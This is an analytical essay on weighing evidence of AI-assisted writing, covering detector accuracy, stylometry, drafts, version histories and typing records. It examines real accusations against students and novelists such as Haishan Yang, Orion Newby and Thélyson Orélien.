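The table also shows that a flag is weak evidence of the kind of help a writer had. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the abstracts the model drafted and 64.4% of those it polished, so a flag is 1.5 times as probable for a drafted abstract as for a polished one. For GPTZero the ratio is 2.2. A pass is more informative. Pangram passed 35.6% of the polished abstracts and 2.6% of the drafted ones, so a pass is about 14 times as probable for a polished abstract. But a dishonest writer can get a pass with a "humanizer",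 a program that rewrites machine text to evade detectors. After Karr and colleagues used one, the detectors flagged at most 4% of the texts that Gemini had written or rewritten.

Stylometric features may do better. In Shan and colleagues' tests, their 14 features separated edited human texts from fully machine-written ones with an AUC of 0.98, but separated edited from unedited human texts with an AUC of only 0.80. EditLens, a neural network trained to measure machine editing, had AUCs of 0.85 on the first task and 0.97 on the second. Averaging the two programs' scores gave AUCs of 0.99 and 0.94. However, nobody had revised the machine-written texts in this test, and a student who hands in a chatbot's essay may well edit it first.

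Baumler and colleagues studied that kind of editing by asking 81 people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or apology letters. For some of these, a model wrote a draft from the person's details, and the person edited it to sound like themselves. Measured with LUAR, the edited drafts moved towards the person's unassisted writing but stayed closer to machine text than to that writing. The unassisted texts were for different tasks, which may have made the edited drafts look less personal than they were. The participants nevertheless felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unassisted texts did. A student who revises a chatbot's essay may therefore sincerely believe that it is in her own voice.

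Commercial detectors also give conflicting results on texts that a person and a machine both contributed to. In a test for the French technology site Clubic, Pangram and GPTZero often recognised fully generated texts but differed on mixed ones (Legouge 2026, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*).

### Drafts and version history

A draft is especially useful because the teacher can compare it with Ines's ten earlier essays too. If it has the same short sentences, frequent dashes and misspelling of "separate", that would suggest that Ines wrote the draft and that the differences in the final version arose during editing.

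The draft needs a reliable date, because a chatbot can turn a finished essay into a "rough draft" in seconds. A copy that Ines emailed to a friend before anyone accused her is better evidence than a file she produces afterwards. An online word processor's version history is better still, since it can show the essay growing over several days, including passages she moved or abandoned. It may also reveal polishing, for example if nearly every sentence changes within a few minutes while the paragraphs keep their order.

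A version history can make an honest writer look guilty. If 700 words appear at once, Ines pasted them from somewhere, but she may have written them in another program. According to the WIRED report that 凤凰网 summarised, authors often switch between documents or record voice notes on their phones, so no single program captures all their work. A missing draft doesn't prove much either, because some people save each new version over the last one, and Ines had no reason to keep her drafts before the accusation.

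### Typing records and file metadata

A typing record shows when someone pressed each key. Composing usually involves more pauses and revisions than copying, so software can use the record to help tell them apart. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) reports that a classifier by Zhang, Deane and Hao distinguished copied from original writing with over 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment. In a later study of large-scale assessments, accuracy could exceed 90%. Typing rhythm can also help to show who was typing. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) proposes comparing the rhythm during an exam with the registered student's, to catch someone else taking it.

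None of this shows where the words came from. Ines might have copied the essay from her own handwritten draft, and her typing would look like copying even though the words were hers. Max Spero, the head of Pangram, notes that a writer can also retype a chatbot's text or use a program that imitates typing. His company sells a rival kind of evidence, but the objection is sound, because a patient cheat could add pauses and corrections while retyping.

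File metadata, which the novelist Thélyson Orélien's publisher has also reported, is easier to obtain but also easier to misread. A word-processor file may record its creator's name, its creation date and the total editing time. If a 2,000-word essay shows only twelve minutes of editing, the text must have come from elsewhere, possibly from an older file of the author's. An editing time of forty hours may only mean that the document was left open. The creator's name may be that of whoever set up the computer, such as a parent.

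Several companies now sell authors a dated record of their writing. The developer of one such tool, ObraVera, concedes that it can show who registered a text and when, but not whether a machine wrote it. A registration from before an accusation at least shows that the author didn't make up that version in response.

### Notes, messages and interviews

If Ines's notebook contains the essay's three main arguments and the page numbers of its quotations, she probably did the research. But she could still have given the notes to a chatbot and asked it to write the essay. Notes are therefore better evidence about the ideas than about the wording, which is what stylometry measures.

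Messages can identify the cause most directly. An order to an essay-selling website or an email from an editor may settle what happened. A chatbot log can show whether Ines asked for polishing ("correct my commas") or drafting ("write 750 words on the Corn Laws"). But she can delete a conversation or show the teacher only one of several, so an innocent-looking log doesn't prove that she asked for nothing else. An honest student would also have no log to show.

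In an interview, the teacher can ask why Ines chose a source, what a difficult sentence means, or what she cut. Good answers show that she understands the essay, but she could also have bought it and studied it. Poor answers may come from nerves, a weak memory or having to discuss the essay in a second language. There seems to be almost no research on how accurately such interviews identify authors.

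Machine polishing can make an honest student fail the interview. One student in Abdulhai and colleagues' collection argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their disadvantages. A model asked to fix the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready for the cars, which no longer followed. A student asked to defend the changed sentence might be baffled by it, even if she wrote the original argument herself. The teacher should show her the original draft, if there is one, before concluding that she doesn't know her own essay.

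Writers can also misjudge their own contribution. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that earlier studies found differences between how much of a text people claimed as their own and how much they had contributed. Asking Ines which programs she used and what she typed into them is therefore better than asking "Did you write this?", because it gives her less to interpret and gives the teacher something to check.

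### One mismatch with two explanations

Suppose Marek's tutor uses Delta to compare the questioned essay with his six earlier texts. The tutor first holds out each earlier text in turn and finds that its distance from the rest is between 0.8 and 1.1. The new essay's distance is 1.5. It also has longer words and more commas than his other work, and Pangram flags it. The tutor then asks for the version history, which could lead to either of two conclusions.

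In the first version of the case, the history covers nineteen days. It begins with an outline that grows into a 2,100-word draft, which leaves out "the" where Marek's earlier essays also do. On the last evening, almost every sentence changes within four minutes, but the arguments stay in the same order. The tutor measures the draft from before that evening and gets 0.9, which is normal for Marek. Marek says he asked a chatbot to improve his English and shows the tutor the conversation. The reasonable conclusion is that Marek wrote the essay and a machine polished it. Whether that was allowed depends on the course rules.

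In the second version, the final essay and its scores are the same, but the history begins the day before the deadline with a paste of 2,000 words. Marek changes the title and two dates, then submits it. He says he wrote the essay offline but can't find the file. He has no notes, and he can explain the general argument but not where he found two of the quotations. Machine drafting is now the more likely explanation. The Pangram flag makes it less likely that a ghostwriter wrote the essay unaided, though a ghostwriter could also have used a chatbot.

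The second conclusion is less certain than the first, because it rests largely on what Marek can't produce. He may have drafted the essay on a laptop that later broke and had a chatbot polish it before he pasted it in. The tutor should give him time to look for a backup or an emailed copy. If he finds a draft reliably dated to the week before, the tutor can measure it, and a result near 0.9 would again suggest polishing.

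## Accusations in schools and publishing

Accusers in real disputes usually have less evidence than Marek's tutor, who had six dated texts, a measured distance and a version history. Some compare the text by eye with the person's earlier work, and others compare it with a general idea of how such a person ought to write. Several accusations against novelists began with an AI detector.

### How well readers spot somebody else's work

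Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-checking software to universities, built Authorship Investigate, a program that compares a student's new essay with earlier ones. Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* describes a trial in which Phillip Dawson of Deakin University in Australia and his colleagues tested an early version. Twenty-four experienced markers each judged 20 assignments, 14 genuine and six bought from essay-selling websites. The markers then saw the program's report on each assignment and could change their verdicts.

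The markers caught 48% of the bought essays on their own and 59% with the reports, so the average marker found 3.5 of the six instead of 2.9. They did not accuse significantly more honest students, though a trial with 24 markers could easily miss a small increase. Turnitin paid for the study and employed one of its authors, but everyone had agreed beforehand to publish the results whatever they were.

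Training may help more than software. Dawson acknowledged that an earlier experiment with Wendy Sutherland-Smith had raised detection by 24 percentage points, compared with 11 for the program. Academics in that earlier experiment spent three hours examining submissions. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different markers and essays.

The markers in the Turnitin trial also knew that they were looking for cheating. In an earlier study, Lines gave markers 26 history assignments bought online without saying where they came from. The markers suspected nothing and passed most of the assignments. A teacher doing routine grading probably catches far fewer than 48%.

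Those essays all came from human ghostwriters. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an experiment in which Minerva Suvanto and colleagues tested whether 119 readers could recognize machine-written fiction. Each reader saw five pairs of passages of about 100 words. One passage in each pair came from a detective novel by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers, and the other was a passage from such a novel rewritten by GPT-4.1. The readers had ninety seconds to pick out the machine's version, and they were right 297 times out of 595, or 49.9%. Suvanto and colleagues also trained classifiers that counted single words, and the best of these was right 98% of the time.

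SmarterArticles goes too far in concluding that an editor who claims to recognise machine prose is reporting an intuition and nothing about the text. An editor reads a whole manuscript and has more than ninety seconds. The contest was also uneven, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled human and machine passages drawn from the same small set of novels, while the readers had only the two passages in front of them. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat "I can just tell" as evidence.

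### Students judged against their earlier essays

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews complaints from higher-education students in England and Wales. Its July 2025 case summary *AI and academic misconduct* concerns a student with autism whose institution alleged that an essay contained large sections of AI-generated text. The student denied this and described the planning and notes behind the essay, but could not attend the hearing because of poor mental health and a bereavement. A disciplinary panel compared the essay with some of the student's other work and found misconduct.

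The student also cited earlier writing in their defence, saying that the institution's detector had previously flagged another of their essays and that the institution had accepted that they had not used AI. This is like running a detector on a writer's old texts, but with only one text. A detector's mistakes tend to cluster on particular writers, as they did in the admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied. The earlier mistake therefore makes the second flag weaker evidence against this student than it would be against a classmate, though it doesn't show that the second flag was wrong.

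The OIA upheld the complaint. It accepted that the panel had examined the essay and had not relied on the detector alone. But the panel had not shown the student all the work it used for comparison, properly considered the evidence of planning, or given sufficient reasons for its decision. When the institution reconsidered the case, it decided there had been no misconduct.

Withholding the comparison texts was a serious fault, because the student may be the only person who can explain why the texts differ. An earlier essay might have been written in an exam or corrected by a tutor. The OIA's *Casework note*, which gives general guidance, allows institutions to compare a text with earlier assessed work but tells them to identify the work they used, so that the student can say whether they approached it differently. It also puts the burden of proof on the institution and asks it to consider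 whether its suspicion reflects a bias against the style of disabled students or people writing in a second language.

Haishan Yang's earlier writing helped raise the suspicion that he had used AI on an exam at the University of Minnesota, but it is less clear whether it influenced the outcome. In August 2024 Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an exam that allowed class materials but prohibited AI. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, says that a professor concluded he had used AI because his answers were inconsistent with his earlier writing style and contained ideas the class had not covered. A colleague also gave a chatbot the exam questions and found its answers comparable to Yang's.

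Yang denied the accusation in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing. The panel decided unanimously that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses, inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work. It did not rely on AI detectors or list a mismatch with his earlier style among its reasons, although such a mismatch may have influenced the graders it trusted.

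A federal court dismissed one of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025, finding that the university had not violated his right to due process. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026. Neither court decided for itself whether Yang had used AI. The appeals judges ruled that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding and that the procedure was fair. Yang had objected that the university interrupted him, limited his cross-examination and admitted unreliable material, including an AI-probability score. He still denies using AI, and Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School* reports that he calls the case a "conspiracy" by his professors.

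The rulings are therefore weak evidence of how good the comparison was. The exam lasted eight hours, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). People write differently in a long exam than in coursework, so a fair test would have compared Yang's answers with earlier exam answers and with other students' answers to the same questions. The experiments on readers also cast doubt on the panel's confidence in its graders, though the graders were specialists in the subject and could judge the sources as well as the prose.

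In a case at Adelphi University in New York, nobody seems to have used the student's earlier writing, though it might have helped. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor. Turnitin's detector scored it 100% AI-generated. His professor also thought it "too advanced" for a first-year student, according to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi University Sued Over AI Allegation* (2025). The professor was comparing Newby with first-year students in general rather than with his own earlier work. Newby denied using AI to write the essay, and two detectors his parents tried rated it 0% AI.

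In January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* annulled the university's finding, holding that it had no valid basis (Marber, 2026). One reason was that the professor had later encouraged Newby to tell the university that he had not used AI. The university had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored the two other detector results and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. The ruling cleared his record but did not decide who or what wrote the essay. Other essays he had written with the same tutor could have shown whether the writing called "too advanced" was normal for him with that help.

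Students sometimes make the accusation themselves. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes an MBA student who complained that the feedback on a dissertation was generic and that a detector had identified part of the feedback as AI-generated. The university denied this and said the marker had followed a set template. The OIA agreed with the university, giving more weight to the marker's account of the work than to the detector. Comparing the feedback with what the same marker had written from the same template before ChatGPT would have been a simple way to test that explanation.

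### The Orélien affair

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die") was one of the most successful French novels of autumn 2026. Its author, Thélyson Orélien, is a 38-year-old Canadian born in Haiti. The novel follows a schoolteacher who flees Haiti's gangs and crosses twelve countries to reach Canada. On 2 September the Goncourt Academy put it on the first list of 16 novels for France's most prestigious literary prize. On 21 September it won a prize from the bookseller Fnac.

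A few hours later, an anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude (roughly, "Denounce your Claude") said that AI had written almost the whole novel. The account had run more than twenty passages, including the first two chapters, through the detector Pangram, and said that Pangram rated nearly all "100% AI". The account had 92 followers, but the post soon had 2.5 million views.

To show how unlikely a mistake was, the account raised the false positive rate that Pangram's maker reports, 0.0041%, to the power of twenty and got about 2 in 10⁸⁸. This calculation is valid only if the passages are independent tests, and passages from one book are not. If they all share whatever misleads the detector, the chance of twenty false flags is about 1 in 24,000. Casaux objected to the calculation the day after the post but still thought the scores raised real questions.

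Orélien replied that he had never used AI to produce texts and that he was assembling a file with his publishers to prove it. Grasset, his French publisher, supported him. Newspapers then ran the novel through other detectors and got conflicting results. Yaktu's *Thélyson Orélien nie avoir utilisé une IA pour écrire son roman* (2026) reports that the Goncourt Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, asked people not to condemn Orélien without proof and said the academy would keep judging the book on its quality unless irrefutable evidence appeared.

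The academy nevertheless removed the novel from its list on 25 September, as Murua (2026) reports in *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*. By then, newspapers had also accused Orélien of copying passages in opinion pieces from 2012 to 2014. His text that won a Radio-Canada prize in 2012 reportedly reproduced the preface to *Le Matin des magiciens*, a book by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier. These allegations rested on matching published passages, not on AI detection, but they made his denial harder to believe.

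The other 15 novels on the Goncourt list also went through Pangram. Claudel said they had passed easily, apart from a few traces he called ridiculous. This is one of the few tests of the detector on recent French literary fiction. If people wrote all 15 and Pangram flagged none of them seriously, its true error rate on such novels could still be as high as 18%, because 15 books is a small sample.

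Samuel Fitoussi, a 29-year-old columnist who has written against "woke" fiction, at first denied running the account that made the accusation. Three days later *Le Figaro*, the conservative newspaper he writes for, revealed that he was behind it, and he said he had worked with four other people. De Vignemont (2026) argues in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* that the group stood to gain politically from bringing down a Black immigrant whose novel had made readers sympathise with migrants. She adds that the scandal publicised the members' own books and media outlets. The group says it wanted to warn people about the spread of machine-written literature and has no links to publishing or to private companies.

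A political motive would not change Pangram's scores, but it could affect which authors the group tested and which results it published. Checking for this would require the full list of books and passages the group ran through the detector. The group later said it had found two more authors who used AI, so it evidently looked at other books.

On 13 October, Orélien published a longer statement. He wrote that no machine had created a single sentence of the novel, and that he had begun it in 2017 and first delivered a draft in 2019. He admitted presenting other people's texts as his own, including part of *Le Matin des magiciens*. He called this an unacceptable mistake of his youth and said it proved nothing about the novel.

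His Quebec publisher, Éditions du Boréal, kept the book on sale but said it had only his word for the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, the day it received the text. *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026) quotes Boréal's view that a publisher should stand by its authors and not demand proof from them.

A week later, on 21 October, Boréal changed its position. It announced that an outside analysis had concluded that AI had helped write the novel, and that it had found AI tags in the metadata of some working documents. Boréal said Orélien had assured it that he had never used AI. It also said it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books. The same day, Orélien told the newspaper *Libération* that he had used AI for "research", according to Bossa (2026) in *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches après sa rupture*.

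The two accounts are partly compatible. In September, Orélien denied using AI to produce texts, which doesn't rule out using it for research. Boréal objects to a broader assurance, that he had not used it at all. The tags may be better evidence than a detector's score, but they don't yet show what the AI did, as Legouge (2026) points out in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*. It may have drafted chapters, polished them, or only answered questions about the route from Haiti to Canada. As of early December 2026, the extent of the machine's writing in the novel remains in dispute.

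A copy of the 2019 draft could do more to settle the matter than a result from another detector. It would predate ChatGPT by three years and be the same story in the same genre. If somebody has it in an old email, a reader could see how many of the published sentences were already in the draft.

### Casaux's check of twenty older texts

François Negroni, a user of X, defended Orélien early on. He argued that Pangram had mistaken Orélien's natural style, a "creolised" French marked by exile, for a machine's, and cited Weixin Liang's 2023 experiment on English essays by non-native writers.

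Casaux replied that the detectors in that experiment reacted to a limited vocabulary and predictable sentences in exam essays by Chinese speakers, which is weak evidence about a Haitian novelist writing in French. Pangram's maker also reports that the current version flagged none of Liang's essays and only one of 24,586 other texts by learners of English. These are the company's own figures, and they also cover English, not French.

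Casaux then tested the claim. He found 20 texts that Orélien had published between 2010 and 2017, retrieving some from web archives, and ran them through Pangram. It labelled 14 as fully human, six as "mixed" and none as AI. ChatGPT did not exist in 2017, so the six "mixed" labels are almost certainly mistakes.

Pangram classified nearly all of the novel's passages as AI-written but none of Orélien's older texts. If his ordinary style had caused the result, Pangram should have flagged the older texts too, so something about the writing had changed. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Negroni's argument, but it doesn't identify the change, which could have come from a chatbot, an editor, or the move from articles to a novel.

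Twenty texts are also too few to show that Pangram never labels his natural writing as AI. If it did so for a share *p* of his texts, the chance of seeing no such label among twenty would be

(1 − p)²⁰.

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. The check therefore can't exclude a true rate of up to about one in seven.

Almost every passage in the novel scored as AI, but the passages come from one book and probably resemble one another, so it may be more accurate to count the novel as a single text. On that assumption, the one-in-seven rate means there could be a 14% chance that Pangram would flag the novel throughout even if Orélien had written every word. If Pangram always flags machine-written novels, its result is about seven times as probable (1 ÷ 0.14) for a machine-written novel as for one he wrote in his own style. On the scale that some forensic experts use, that ratio is only "weak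 support". The true ratio may be much higher, since Pangram makes very few mistakes on other people's texts, but Casaux's twenty texts can't establish that.

The six "mixed" labels complicate the result. They make up 30% of the sample, whereas Pangram labelled at most 2.8% of Isley and colleagues' pre-ChatGPT admissions essays "AI" or "mixed". Those essays were in English and were checked with an older version of Pangram, but the gap is large. Something in Orélien's older texts does seem to mislead the detector a little. It is therefore still plausible that Orélien's style raises the score, but not enough for an "AI" label, which is a weaker version of Negroni's argument.

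Genre is another problem. The older texts that Casaux links to are articles on subjects such as poetry and the languages of the Caribbean, not fiction. Kiefer and colleagues found that one person's style can differ a good deal between articles and stories, and a detector may likewise give different results for a novelist's dialogue and his essays. The latest of the twenty texts also predates the novel by nine years, long enough for a writer's style to change considerably.

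Newspapers accuse Orélien of copying in texts from 2012 to 2014, and Casaux's twenty texts date from 2010 to 2017. If any of the twenty contain copied passages, Pangram was partly judging somebody else's prose. If five did, the check could use only the other 15 and could exclude only rates above 18%. An analyst would need to search all twenty for copied passages before using them as a standard.

Casaux also says that the difference in style between the old texts and the novel is obvious to anyone who can still read. He may be right, but he judged by eye and knew which texts were which. A fairer test would be to give readers unlabelled passages by Orélien and several other writers, all on similar subjects, and ask them which share an author.

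A better test of the "accent" claim doesn't need Orélien's writing. Haitian novelists published a good deal of fiction in French long before ChatGPT, and anyone could run a few hundred passages from it through Pangram. If Pangram classified them as human-written, it would be difficult to argue that it mistakes Haitian French for machine prose. If it flagged many of them, its scores for *C'était ça ou mourir* would be very weak evidence that a machine wrote the book.

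### Novelists with no earlier fiction

Orélien at least had old articles to compare against. Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, was selling his first novel, a crime story, and SmarterArticles mentions no earlier fiction by him. He may well have written scientific papers or a thesis chapter, but they would be a poor standard for judging the novel.

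In July 2026, Macmillan's imprint Minotaur Books won an auction among fourteen bidders for two books by Falade. On 29 July his agents, Europa Content, withdrew the manuscript. Marc Gerald, one of the agents, said the agency had asked Falade about AI during the submission and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency also indicated that parts of his account had changed. It did not claim that a machine had written the book.

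Falade denies using AI to write it. He says the story, characters, structure and voice are his own, and he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages from when he was writing it. He acknowledges running an AI model on his own computer for research, including questions about the chemistry of disposing of a body. He also sees a "troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work can't be his own.

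Europa Content had not used a detector, because it found Falade's explanation convincing at the time. Some trade publications said that they had run the manuscript through Pangram, and Falade says that a journalist submitted it to detection software without his consent. The resulting report counted 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y".

Such counts are almost meaningless without the text's length and a standard of comparison. Forty-six dashes would be very few in a 90,000-word novel, about one every 2,000 words, but in a 2,000-word extract they would be one every 43 words. Even a high rate might be normal for Falade, just as twelve dashes per thousand words are normal for Ines. Because Falade has no earlier fiction, an analyst would have to use his drafts as the standard, after establishing reliable dates for them.

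But drafts don't always settle the question. In November 2026, the British agent Sara O'Keefe told colleagues that there were doubts about *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens that already had several foreign publishers. According to an account Kathleen Schmidt shared, Pangram had flagged the book but two other detectors had not. Mertens had given O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of plans for the characters and plot, but O'Keefe wrote that there was still significant doubt about the novel.

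The Bookseller reports in *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* that Mertens denies using AI to write her book and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote it herself. Her eleven drafts could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on when she saved them and how the text developed from one to the next.

Orélien, Falade and Mertens were all first-time novelists. This limits how well earlier writing can settle such disputes, because publishers have the most reason to doubt unknown authors, who have the least earlier work to compare a manuscript with.

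### What an accusation costs

The student with autism is the only person in these cases whose accuser decided that there was no misconduct. Until then, the student had a mark of zero and could earn at most a bare pass by resubmitting. A judge restored Newby's record by annulling the university's finding against him, almost fourteen months after the university made it. His essay had received a zero, and the university had ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The accusations against Yang, Orélien, Falade and Mertens remain disputed.

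An accusation can do most of its harm before anyone establishes whether it is true. Yang also lost his student visa because he was expelled. Falade lost a deal worth $2.4 million according to SmarterArticles, though Vanguard's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026) puts it at $2 million. He says that the rumours started suddenly and that "no one asked me anything".

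Orélien lost his place on the Goncourt list four days after the first post. Winning the prize can add hundreds of thousands of sales, though he was one of sixteen contenders. His German publisher, Rowohlt, has since cancelled an edition planned for spring 2027, citing undisclosed use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). He says he has suffered racist attacks since arriving in France, and that people who credit a machine with his book are denying his humanity as well as his talent. If Boréal is right about the novel, some of these losses follow from his own conduct, though the racist attacks would be wrong either way.

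Publishers have a financial reason to withdraw from a book deal before the facts are clear. Under American law, machine-generated text without enough human authorship has no copyright protection, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the rule that an author must be human. A publisher that pays millions for a novel is buying the exclusive right to sell it, and doubt about who wrote the text makes that right less valuable. An innocent author can therefore lose a contract because nobody can prove where the manuscript came from, and readers who hear that the publisher has withdrawn will probably assume that a machine wrote the book.
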